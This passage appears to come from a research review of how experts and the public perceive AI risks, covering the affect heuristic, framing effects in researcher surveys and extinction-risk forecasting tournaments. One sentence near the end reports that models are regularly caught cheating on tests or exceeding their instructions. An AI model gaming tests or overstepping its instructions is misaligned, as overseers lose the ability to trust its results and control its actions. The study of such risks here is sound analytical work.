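It would also explain why the experts gave the destruction of humanity a fairly low risk rating. They considered it one of the worst outcomes on the list but thought it would not happen. The public gave high risk ratings even to some scenarios it thought unlikely, such as AI making political decisions (63) or administering justice (65).

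### The affect heuristic

People often judge how risky and how useful something is from one overall feeling about it, a shortcut that psychologists call the **affect heuristic**. For example, someone who likes the idea of AI reading X-rays will tend to call it useful and safe, while someone who finds the idea creepy will tend to call it useless and dangerous, even if neither knows how often the software misses a tumor.

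The usual sign of the heuristic is a negative correlation between judged risk and judged benefit, which Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic described in 1994. This is suspicious because actual risk and benefit often rise together. People tend to abandon dangerous technologies that do little good, so the dangerous ones still in use, such as cars or strong medicines, tend to be very useful.

Brauner and colleagues found a correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Views of AI's benefits therefore accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in perceived risk among the public and 9 percent among the experts (the squares of the correlations). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, even with only 119 experts, because the 95 percent confidence interval for their correlation runs from −0.45 to −0.12. The difference does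 not necessarily mean that experts are much less prone to the bias.

A negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit can be reasonable. A diagnostic program that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and more useful, so a person with good evidence that AI makes many mistakes should rate its risks higher and its benefits lower. If people disagree about how well AI works, their ratings of risk and benefit will then be negatively correlated, even if each person has reasoned carefully.

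The experts' weaker correlation could have explanations other than less bias. Their general attitudes to AI may have varied less than the public's, which would weaken the correlation even if they relied on their feelings just as much. They were also younger and more often male than the public. *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.31 between AI's perceived risk to society and its perceived value to society, almost the same as that of the German experts. Its 291 participants were members of an online panel, mostly from Europe, with an average age of 27, and they rated their own knowledge of AI as middling. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because this study asked about AI in general, but its result shows that a correlation near −0.3 isn't proof of expertise.

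Across scenarios, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.53 for experts and −0.52 for the public, so both groups similarly tended to see riskier scenarios as less useful. This isn't clear evidence of bias, because the choice of scenarios makes a negative correlation almost inevitable. A list that includes both "AI destroys humanity" and "AI improves our health" would produce one even among people with no feelings about AI. Brauner and colleagues warn that their selection of topics could create spurious correlations.

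An experiment can separate feeling from evidence better than a survey can. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, though they had been told nothing about it. Brauner and colleagues didn't change what anyone knew, so their correlations are consistent with the affect heuristic in both groups but can't show how strong it is in either.

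### Dread and serious mistakes

Dread is the best predictor of perceived risk in most psychometric studies, and a much larger recent study confirms this. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on the nine classic scales. The scales explained about 82 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Most of their predictive power came from a single component that combined dread and fatal consequences with other features and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk.

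Their ratings can't show how the public compares the three AI dangers, because a rating of "artificial intelligence" covers all of them. Hussain and colleagues also found that the nine scales leave something out, since the explained share rose to 91 percent when they added which words people associate with each risk.

Research on attitudes to AI has mostly asked how serious the consequences would be, rather than asking about dread directly. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) had 221 Americans rate how consequential 27 tasks were, from −50 to +50. They chose this rating as a close parallel to dread. Diagnosing disease was rated highest, at 39, and evaluating jokes lowest, at −24. In a later experiment with 502 people, one group rated the riskiness of an AI driving a car at 64 out of 100, and another rated that of an AI recommending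 music at 21. Consequences may not explain the whole gap, because the two tasks also differ in how many people have used AI for them and in whether a user can overrule the AI in time.

*The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) adapted the psychometric method to 17 tasks and surveyed 923 people in Switzerland. Participants rated how risky an error in each task would be, from 0 to 100, and how much they would prefer AI to a human for the task.

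| Task | Risk if something goes wrong | Preferred share of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making a medical diagnosis | 72 | 33 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 71 | 22 |
| Driving a car | 71 | 28 |
| Programming software | 52 | 62 |
| Searching for information | 40 | 67 |
| Writing a novel | 28 | 29 |
| Composing a song | 25 | 33 |

People wanted little AI in medicine and the courts, where errors could ruin someone's life, but they also wanted little in novels and songs, where errors do hardly any harm. Across all 17 tasks, the correlation between the two columns is only about −0.3. People evidently have reasons unrelated to danger for keeping AI out of an activity, and some resistance to AI that looks like fear may be a belief that humans should do the work. That could matter for displacement, since losing work to AI would affect a songwriter in ways beyond lost income.

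Both studies asked about errors in ordinary use, which are not quite the same as any of the three dangers. Their results suggest that serious consequences make a use of AI seem riskier, but they don't show how much people's dread of misalignment differs from their dread of misuse.

### Control

Lack of control is part of what misalignment means, so a group that cares strongly about control should rank misalignment high. Fear of losing control is common among the public. Robert Wiblin, summarizing a 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, gives the fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable as one reason for Americans' growing apprehension.

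*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 people. Those who saw AI as more autonomous, meaning more able to operate without human instructions, also saw it as more of a threat to society (a correlation of 0.28). Those who thought AI's interests matched those of its users, which the paper calls interdependence, saw less threat (−0.28). Autonomy and mismatched interests together come close to describing misalignment. How intelligent people thought AI was, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how much of a threat they saw (0.05).

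The survey also asked how much people felt that AI put important areas of their own lives beyond their control. Most people hardly felt this, and the average was 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But those who did feel it saw much more threat to society (0.55).

In two experiments with 400 people each, Zhao and colleagues varied how autonomous an AI system was in a shopping or banking scenario, and how well its interests matched the user's. Greater autonomy and less closely matched interests both increased belief in conspiracy theories about AI, such as the idea that it secretly monitors people to control humanity. In most cases, a greater sense of threat to society statistically explained at least part of the effect. A further study found similar results in the United States and China. These are among the few findings in this field that show cause and effect, but the final outcome was belief in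 conspiracies rather than a rating of risk, and no experts took part.

Some of Brauner and colleagues' scenarios form pairs that differ mainly in how much people hand over to AI. The table shows the average risk ratings.

| AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 5 |
| decides on medical treatments | 46 | 13 |
| is always subordinate to us in working life | 13 | 15 |
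| occupies leadership positions in working life | 41 | 45 |

The public more than doubled its risk rating when AI moved from diagnosis to deciding on treatment, while the experts' rating rose by only 8 points, which is within the margin of error. But the experts reacted as strongly as the public to AI taking leadership positions. Control therefore seems to matter to both groups, though they may disagree about where losing it is dangerous. The experts saw little risk in AI that drives cars (−11) or flies planes (−13), while the public saw a good deal (36 and 37). Some experts may have been comparing the software with human drivers and pilots, who also make mistakes.

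Petrova reports that the journal version sorts the scenarios into two clusters according to how participants rated them. One contains supportive systems, such as health monitors, and the other autonomous, dominant systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. Experts and the public both made this distinction, but the public was quicker to treat the autonomous systems as a severe threat.

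### Newness and the unknown

Little-known hazards seemed slightly safer than familiar ones in the 2013 ratings. Hussain and colleagues found that newness and ignorance were associated at least as closely with the component dominated by dread as with a separate "unknown" component. The two classic factors, dread and the unknown, may therefore be harder to tell apart than the early maps suggest.

The best evidence on how unknown AI seems to people comes from Japan. In *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (a survey of how people perceive the risks of developing and using AI), Tanibe (2026) asked 1,000 people in December 2024 about six risks of AI's spread. The most common concern was that AI would create risks nobody had anticipated, which 65.8 percent of participants expected. It also had a higher average rating than unemployment, overconfidence in AI, declining mental abilities, weaker relationships and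 damage to human dignity. Tanibe takes this as a sign that people see AI as an unknown technology.

Some of this result has a simpler explanation. A risk nobody has anticipated could be almost anything, so it is easier to agree with than a specific prediction. Agreement also doesn't imply great alarm, since 46 percent of the same people thought AI's good sides outweighed its bad ones and only 16 percent thought the reverse.

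People to whom AI felt close and familiar were less concerned about unanticipated risks, while those who did better on a quiz of basic science were more concerned. Neither familiarity nor quiz score was clearly related to concern about unemployment. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why people who knew more science were more concerned. Tanibe suggests that they follow news about AI more closely and so have a stronger sense of how unpredictable it is. The same might be true of some AI researchers, though the survey didn't include a separate group of them.

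Tanibe also had participants rate separately how likely and how bad nine uses and leaks of personal data would be. They rated companies training AI on what users type into a chatbot as the most likely of the nine, but also the least bad. They rated leaks caused by cyberattacks as the worst, though less likely than this training.

### Delay, choice and fairness

Fewer studies compare the three dangers on the remaining features, and some of the scales fit AI badly. The classic immediacy scale measures how quickly death follows, not how many years away the danger is. A misaligned system might cause a catastrophe decades from now that unfolds within hours, which would count as immediate on this scale but remote in ordinary speech. Brauner and colleagues collected likelihood ratings for the next ten years, which partly reflect how far off people think the danger is but not how quickly it would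 kill.

None of these studies measured how voluntary the three dangers seem. A few of the German scenarios give a hint, because people can refuse some uses of AI more easily than others. The public saw little risk in AI that helps with one's own tasks (2) or talks with elderly people in care (−6), but a lot in AI that supervises people's private lives (67) or knows everything about them (61). The experts' ratings for the same four uses were −35, −23, 65 and 74. The intrusive uses are also more harmful in other ways, so choice may not be the main reason for the difference. Choice can hardly explain how people rank the three dangers, since almost nobody chooses to be defrauded, laid off or caught up in an AI catastrophe. It might help explain why the people who build AI worry less about it, since they have chosen to take part.

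In the German survey, experts saw more risk than the public did in several scenarios about power and unequal treatment. This is surprising because researchers often portray experts as concerned with technical risks and the public as concerned with social ones.

| AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| prefers certain groups of people | 38 | 62 |
| divides society | 47 | 58 |
| is influenced by an elite | 45 | 57 |
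| controls what messages we receive | 56 | 65 |
| prevents crimes | 15 | 32 |

Most of these differences are small enough that they could individually be due to chance. Together they suggest that experts are at least as worried as the public in some areas, despite their lower average rating. The experts also thought it much more likely that AI would favor certain groups (67 compared with 13), perhaps because they knew of research on biased systems. Their higher rating for preventing crime may reflect concern about surveillance.

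Fairness also includes who gains and who loses. For nearly every risk, the specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study saw a mismatch between those harmed and those responsible, so their answers don't show whether unfairness makes one danger rank above another.

### How the three dangers score

No published study seems to have had both AI experts and the public rate misalignment, misuse and displacement on the classic psychometric scales. The nearest parallel is *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (Elena and Johnson, 2015), which applied psychometric scales to online storage and computing. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, the experts had more specific concerns, such as data security, while the public was more likely to feel a generalized dread.

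Comparing the three AI dangers therefore requires a good deal of inference. In the table below, "measured" means that both groups in the German survey rated a matching scenario on a question close to the feature. "Inferred" means that the entry is based on the nature of the danger and on the related studies. The public's rating is listed first and the experts' second.

| Feature | Misalignment | Misuse | Displacement |
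|---|---|---|---|
| Dread, judged by value if it happened | High: −46 / −51 (measured) | Very high: −66 / −92 (measured) | Medium for the public, low for experts: −34 / 3 (measured) |
| Lack of control | Very high, almost by definition (inferred) | Medium, since policing and security help (inferred) | High for workers, lower for governments (inferred) |
| Newness | High (inferred) | Medium: new tools for old crimes (inferred) | Low: machines have long replaced workers (inferred) |
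| Delay between cause and harm | Uncertain (inferred) | Mostly short (inferred) | Medium: losses can build up over years (inferred) |
| Lack of choice | High (inferred) | High (inferred) | High (inferred) |
| Unfairness | Medium: few profit, but everyone is at risk (inferred) | High: criminals gain and victims lose (inferred) | High: owners and customers gain, workers lose (inferred) |

Even the measured row only approximates dread, since value ratings measure how good or bad people think an outcome would be, not how much they fear it. Value is also so closely correlated with perceived risk in this survey (−0.80 for the public and −0.75 for the experts) that using one to explain the other is nearly circular.

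On the classic map, misalignment would probably lie near nuclear power at the upper right, because it is new, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Misuse would be lower, closer to handguns, and displacement further left. The public rated criminal misuse 11 points riskier than loss of control, although misalignment should have ranked first if both dread and the unknown increased perceived risk. This rating fits better with the 2013 results, in which handguns ranked above nuclear power. Likelihood may also have mattered, since both groups thought criminal misuse was by far the most probable of the three.

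The table doesn't explain why job loss is Americans' most common fear in Anthropic's survey. Job loss scores high on unfairness and lack of choice, but no higher than misuse, and it scores lower than misuse on dread. Differences between Germany and the United States, or between 2023 and 2025, might explain some of this mismatch. The scales may also be part of the reason, since none of them measures whether people would lose their income, standing or sense of being useful.

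## Experiments that change the wording or the message

Surveys can show that people who think AI is hard to control also tend to fear it, but not whether one belief causes the other. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees which text, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the text. In a message experiment, people read something new, such as a news story. If their answers change, they may have learned something, so the change needn't be a mistake. In a wording experiment, researchers ask the same question in different words. If wording that should make no difference changes the answers, psychologists call the change a **framing effect**, and at least one set of answers must be unreliable.

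### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

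One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance alone.

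| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

The extinction headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.25, equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point. In June, on a ten-point version of the same question, the rise was 0.31 and could have been chance.

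The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the adjusted threshold. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce that fall, and its result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In June, participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and concludes from these experiments that worry about one danger from AI usually adds to worry about another. The rise of 0.18 in February supports this, but the smaller rise in June could be chance, and the two worries may be fairly independent. The ratings also let participants give both dangers a 9, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing has to pick a subject. This matters because part of the critics'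 complaint is about the attention of legislators and journalists.

People rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of present harms and of AI's benefits. Taken literally, these ratings would mean that people consider human extinction about as significant as biased hiring software. Brauner and colleagues' German participants gave similarly puzzling answers when they rated how bad extinction would be. A caption in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, says that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. But the main ratings were of capability, likelihood and impact, which are not the same as fear.

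Participants also answered right after reading, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. Extinction warnings have since become more prominent. In September 2026, for example, CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Reading a few more headlines might have less effect on people who have already seen many.

### Messages that people say would make them act

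In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The four authors work for organizations involved in advocacy (the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State), and they wrote the paper to advise campaigners for stricter AI rules.

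They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, 15 times over. Pollsters call this maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all the messages must average about zero. Some message must come last even if all 18 are persuasive. The method therefore ranks the messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is.

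Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

About as many people worry about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs, but messages about jobs seem much better at making people want to act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they worry about losing control. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

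The first of Trippenbach and colleagues' three explanations is that people avoid reminders of their own death. But weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and messages about these weapons did better. Searches for "AI suicide" also jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a teenager's death, while searches for "AI extinction" remained rare.

Their second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. This could explain why people think a catastrophe is far away, but not why those who expect one would fail to act.

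The third possible mechanism is that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives. This fits the success of messages about jobs, but people aged 65 and over, many of them presumably retired, were among the most responsive to those messages. People without children ranked the messages about children second. So people may respond to a danger as long as it threatens someone they can easily picture. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these mechanisms in the case of AI. A simpler possibility is that many people think extinction is unlikely, or doubt that a petition would prevent it.

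Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made a person doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Different messages about extinction might also have done better. People may not do what they say they would, either. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about the danger to jobs but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

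### Asking AI researchers for a date or a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of framing effects in experts. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. The forecasts are dated because AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the survey's experiments still show how much a question's framing affects researchers' answers.

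One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions ask about points on the same curve,

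$$F(t) = P(\text{machines reach this level within } t \text{ years})$$

People who get the first version estimate how many years it will take for an event to reach a given probability, while those who get the second estimate the probability that it will happen within a given number of years. Someone with a settled opinion should give answers on the same curve of probability over time, whichever version they answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

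Researchers asked for dates put a 50 percent chance on machines outperforming people at everything within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities reached 50 percent only at 34 years. The first group's answers imply that this would probably happen within 20 years, and the second group's imply that it probably wouldn't. The researchers were assigned to the two groups at random, so the gap is a framing effect.

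Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found framing effects on the same kind of forecast in 2019. The cause is less clear. Mentioning 40 years may make a long wait seem reasonable, or asking for the year with a 10 percent chance may make people think about early arrival.

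The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and the expected date moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers did change their minds, since even the later of the two 2023 figures was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. But someone comparing two surveys with different wording could easily mistake a framing effect for a change of opinion.

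### Tasks or occupations

Another group of researchers forecast the full automation of labor, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later.

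Some of the 69-year gap may come from other differences between the questions rather than from framing. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that seems very hard to automate could lead them to give a later date for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

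A survey about displacement could make the danger seem near or remote depending on whether it asks about tasks or jobs. The choice also affects what the public hears from experts. The forecast based on tasks, which gives the earlier date, has been far more widely reported than the one based on occupations, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey.

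The researchers also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses. Only 47 percent thought so of near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. Ranked by extreme concern, a catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh and economic powerlessness ninth. These researchers therefore put misuse first, but two of the three dangers were described in an extreme form, which may have affected the order.

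Grace and colleagues compare the 47 percent with polls of Americans from the same year. In one poll, half of respondents were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in another, 68 percent were concerned about mass unemployment. The researchers suggest that more extreme wording may make a danger seem less likely and so reduce concern. But mass unemployment is more extreme than AI replacing jobs, and more people were concerned about it. The polls had different samples and questions, so comparing them can't show how the wording affected concern.

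### Three questions about extinction

Each researcher also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Cause and period in the question | Researchers | Median answer | Share answering 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
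| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Only the second question is specifically about misalignment. A catastrophe from uncontrollable AI is also a catastrophe from AI advances, so it can't be more likely, but the researchers' median estimate for it was higher. Spelling out how a disaster could happen may make it easier to imagine. In the experiment with the car that wouldn't start, the mechanics made a related mistake by giving too little weight to causes missing from their diagram.

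But the difference is smaller than it looks from the medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a few more people choose 10. The shares in the last column differ by only 4 points, which could be chance, although the 2022 survey found the same pair of medians. Limiting the period to 100 years lowered the share by 6 points, as expected, since a catastrophe within a century is less likely than one at any time.

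The survey also asked how much society should prioritize research on AI safety, and gave examples of such research. In 2023, a randomly chosen half of the researchers saw an additional example about bias in AI, which made no difference to their answers. Overall, 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

A different experiment found a far larger effect among members of the public. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way, a difference that would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

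AI researchers might also give much lower numbers after seeing such examples. Grace (2025) doubts this in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million but wants to type a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10 percent or more, and it is hard to believe they meant a tiny chance. Those who had thought most about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates, although they had presumably come across other rare risks.

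Grace's last argument is the weakest, because people who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to think about it. She also points out that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that the lower numbers aren't necessarily better. The odds of being killed by lightning come from counting yearly deaths, but nobody can count extinctions that way, and the lightning example may have suggested what a sensible answer looks like.

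### Whether to ask researchers for forecasts at all

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they could foresee the future. They also point out that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace replies that the answers are useful even if they are poor forecasts. The survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She also argues that governments have to guess at a technology's future harms and benefits when they decide to regulate it or speed it up. The stated guesses of many informed people, she says, are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. But she accepts that researchers' predictions change with the wording of the question, and she recommends treating them as rough estimates.

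Her first argument holds up well against framing effects. At least 38 percent of the researchers who answered each question gave a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction or something as bad. Her second argument is weaker when a decision depends on the actual number. A government planning for mass unemployment needs to know whether it has 20 years or 90, and it can't learn that from these answers.

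On the charge of bias, Grace notes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5 percent. Worried volunteers are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But since people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent may partly be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

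Researchers can also introduce a wording problem when they report their results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, to predict what share of the panel would later say that a scenario of rapid progress best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23 percent. After criticism, the institute stopped presenting this figure as the probability of rapid progress, according to a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two can differ because an expert could be sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and still think that all of them would be wrong.

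In a newer survey of AI researchers, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress. The increase may be a response to events such as the Hugging Face break-in, but some of it could come from the wording, because Grace and colleagues asked which speed would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, rather than whether to slow down or stop. AI Impacts ran that survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

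### Framing effects in experts and in the public

None of these experiments gave AI researchers and the public the same text or the same pair of questions. The table shows which group each one tested.

| Change | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for probabilities instead of dates | Forecast twice as far away | Not tested here |
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | Forecast 69 years later, though the questions differed in other ways | Not tested here |
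| Naming loss of control as the cause of extinction | Slightly higher estimates, possibly by chance | Not tested here |
| Giving the odds of other rare events | Not tested here | Estimates almost a million times lower |
| Reading warnings about AI | No clear effect in Field's small experiment | AI seems slightly more capable of catastrophe |

Framing affects experts too, but the table doesn't show whether it affects them more or less than the public. The very large effect of example odds comes from tests on lay people only, and AI researchers might respond differently. Field's experiment doesn't establish that experts are harder to persuade, because it was too small to rule out a change like the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found.

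The wording experiments on AI researchers also dealt with dates and probabilities. They show that a survey's wording can make a danger look decades closer or somewhat more likely. None of them had researchers rank misalignment, misuse and displacement under two different wordings, so they don't show whether wording changes which danger researchers put first.

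## Can experts' judgments be checked against outcomes?

An expert whose forecast shifts by decades when someone rewords the question may still be closer to the truth than a lay person. Comparing forecasts with what later happened tests this directly. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70 percent of them. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that weather forecasters usually come close to this. Studies of bridge players also found good calibration, while studies of clinical psychologists and of people who judge maize found it poor.

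### Learnability

Wright and colleagues attribute much of the difference to **learnability**, or how well a person can learn to judge a certain kind of event. Learnability depends on relevant past data, a sound model of what causes the event, and above all feedback on earlier judgments. A weather forecaster has all of these and knows by the next day whether it rained. Experts also do better when a question resembles their daily work and they can answer in a familiar form. In one experiment, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when giving percentages than when giving odds. This result is some reason to distrust the tiny estimates of extinction risk that college graduates gave in the form "1 in X".

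Feedback helps only people who pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but they were no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to keep track. Feedback can also come too late. An insurance underwriter may not learn for 20 years that a customer was a bad risk, and insurers assess junior underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones. Wright and colleagues think this is why the underwriters in their study did little better than students.

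Acting on a forecast can also make the outcome a poor test of it. A waiter who expects a poor tip from a table may serve it badly, get the poor tip and conclude that he was right. Warnings about AI could instead prevent the harm they predict. If developers take precautions because researchers warned them, and nothing goes wrong, both a researcher who predicted disaster and one who dismissed the idea can feel that they were right.

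Job displacement has the longest record of the three AI dangers. Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and governments publish employment figures every month. But few AI researchers forecast employment for a living, so labor economists are better placed to learn from this record than most people surveyed as AI experts. Even economists can't observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

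Experts can learn from outcomes how to judge some kinds of misuse. Fraud and hacking happen daily, and a bank's fraud team soon finds out which of its suspicions were correct. But many victims never report the crime, and investigators can't always tell whether the criminal used AI. Nobody has comparable experience of an epidemic that terrorists designed with AI.

Misalignment is similar. Researchers regularly catch models cheating on tests or exceeding their instructions, and can learn from this which safeguards work. But they get no feedback on the chance that a much more capable system will permanently escape human control. Wright and colleagues conclude that experts' estimates are suspect when the event happens rarely, if ever, and are probably as poor as lay people's. They advise that in such cases one can only check that an expert's probabilities don't contradict one another. Framing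 effects in surveys of AI researchers suggest that many of their forecasts would fail even this test.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful estimates of such events than a survey can provide. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and debated them in teams, with prizes for good explanations. The table shows the median forecasts on AI, from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

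| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, though only 29 AI experts answered the question. The two groups agreed more about priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent such disasters. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They may have thought that work on AI risk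 was short of money, or they may have been thinking of extinction, which they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause.

The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the distant questions it rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants who were good at this gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, below even the superforecasters' overall median.

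This would be a strong argument for the lower estimates if people who predict opinions well also predicted the distant future well, but nobody knows whether they do. The superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' opinions. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may already have known those opinions.

### Why debate barely closed the gap

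After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's mind much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially. It would make more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how much long-term risk other participants saw. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts need not be a sign of bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual predictions for 2024.

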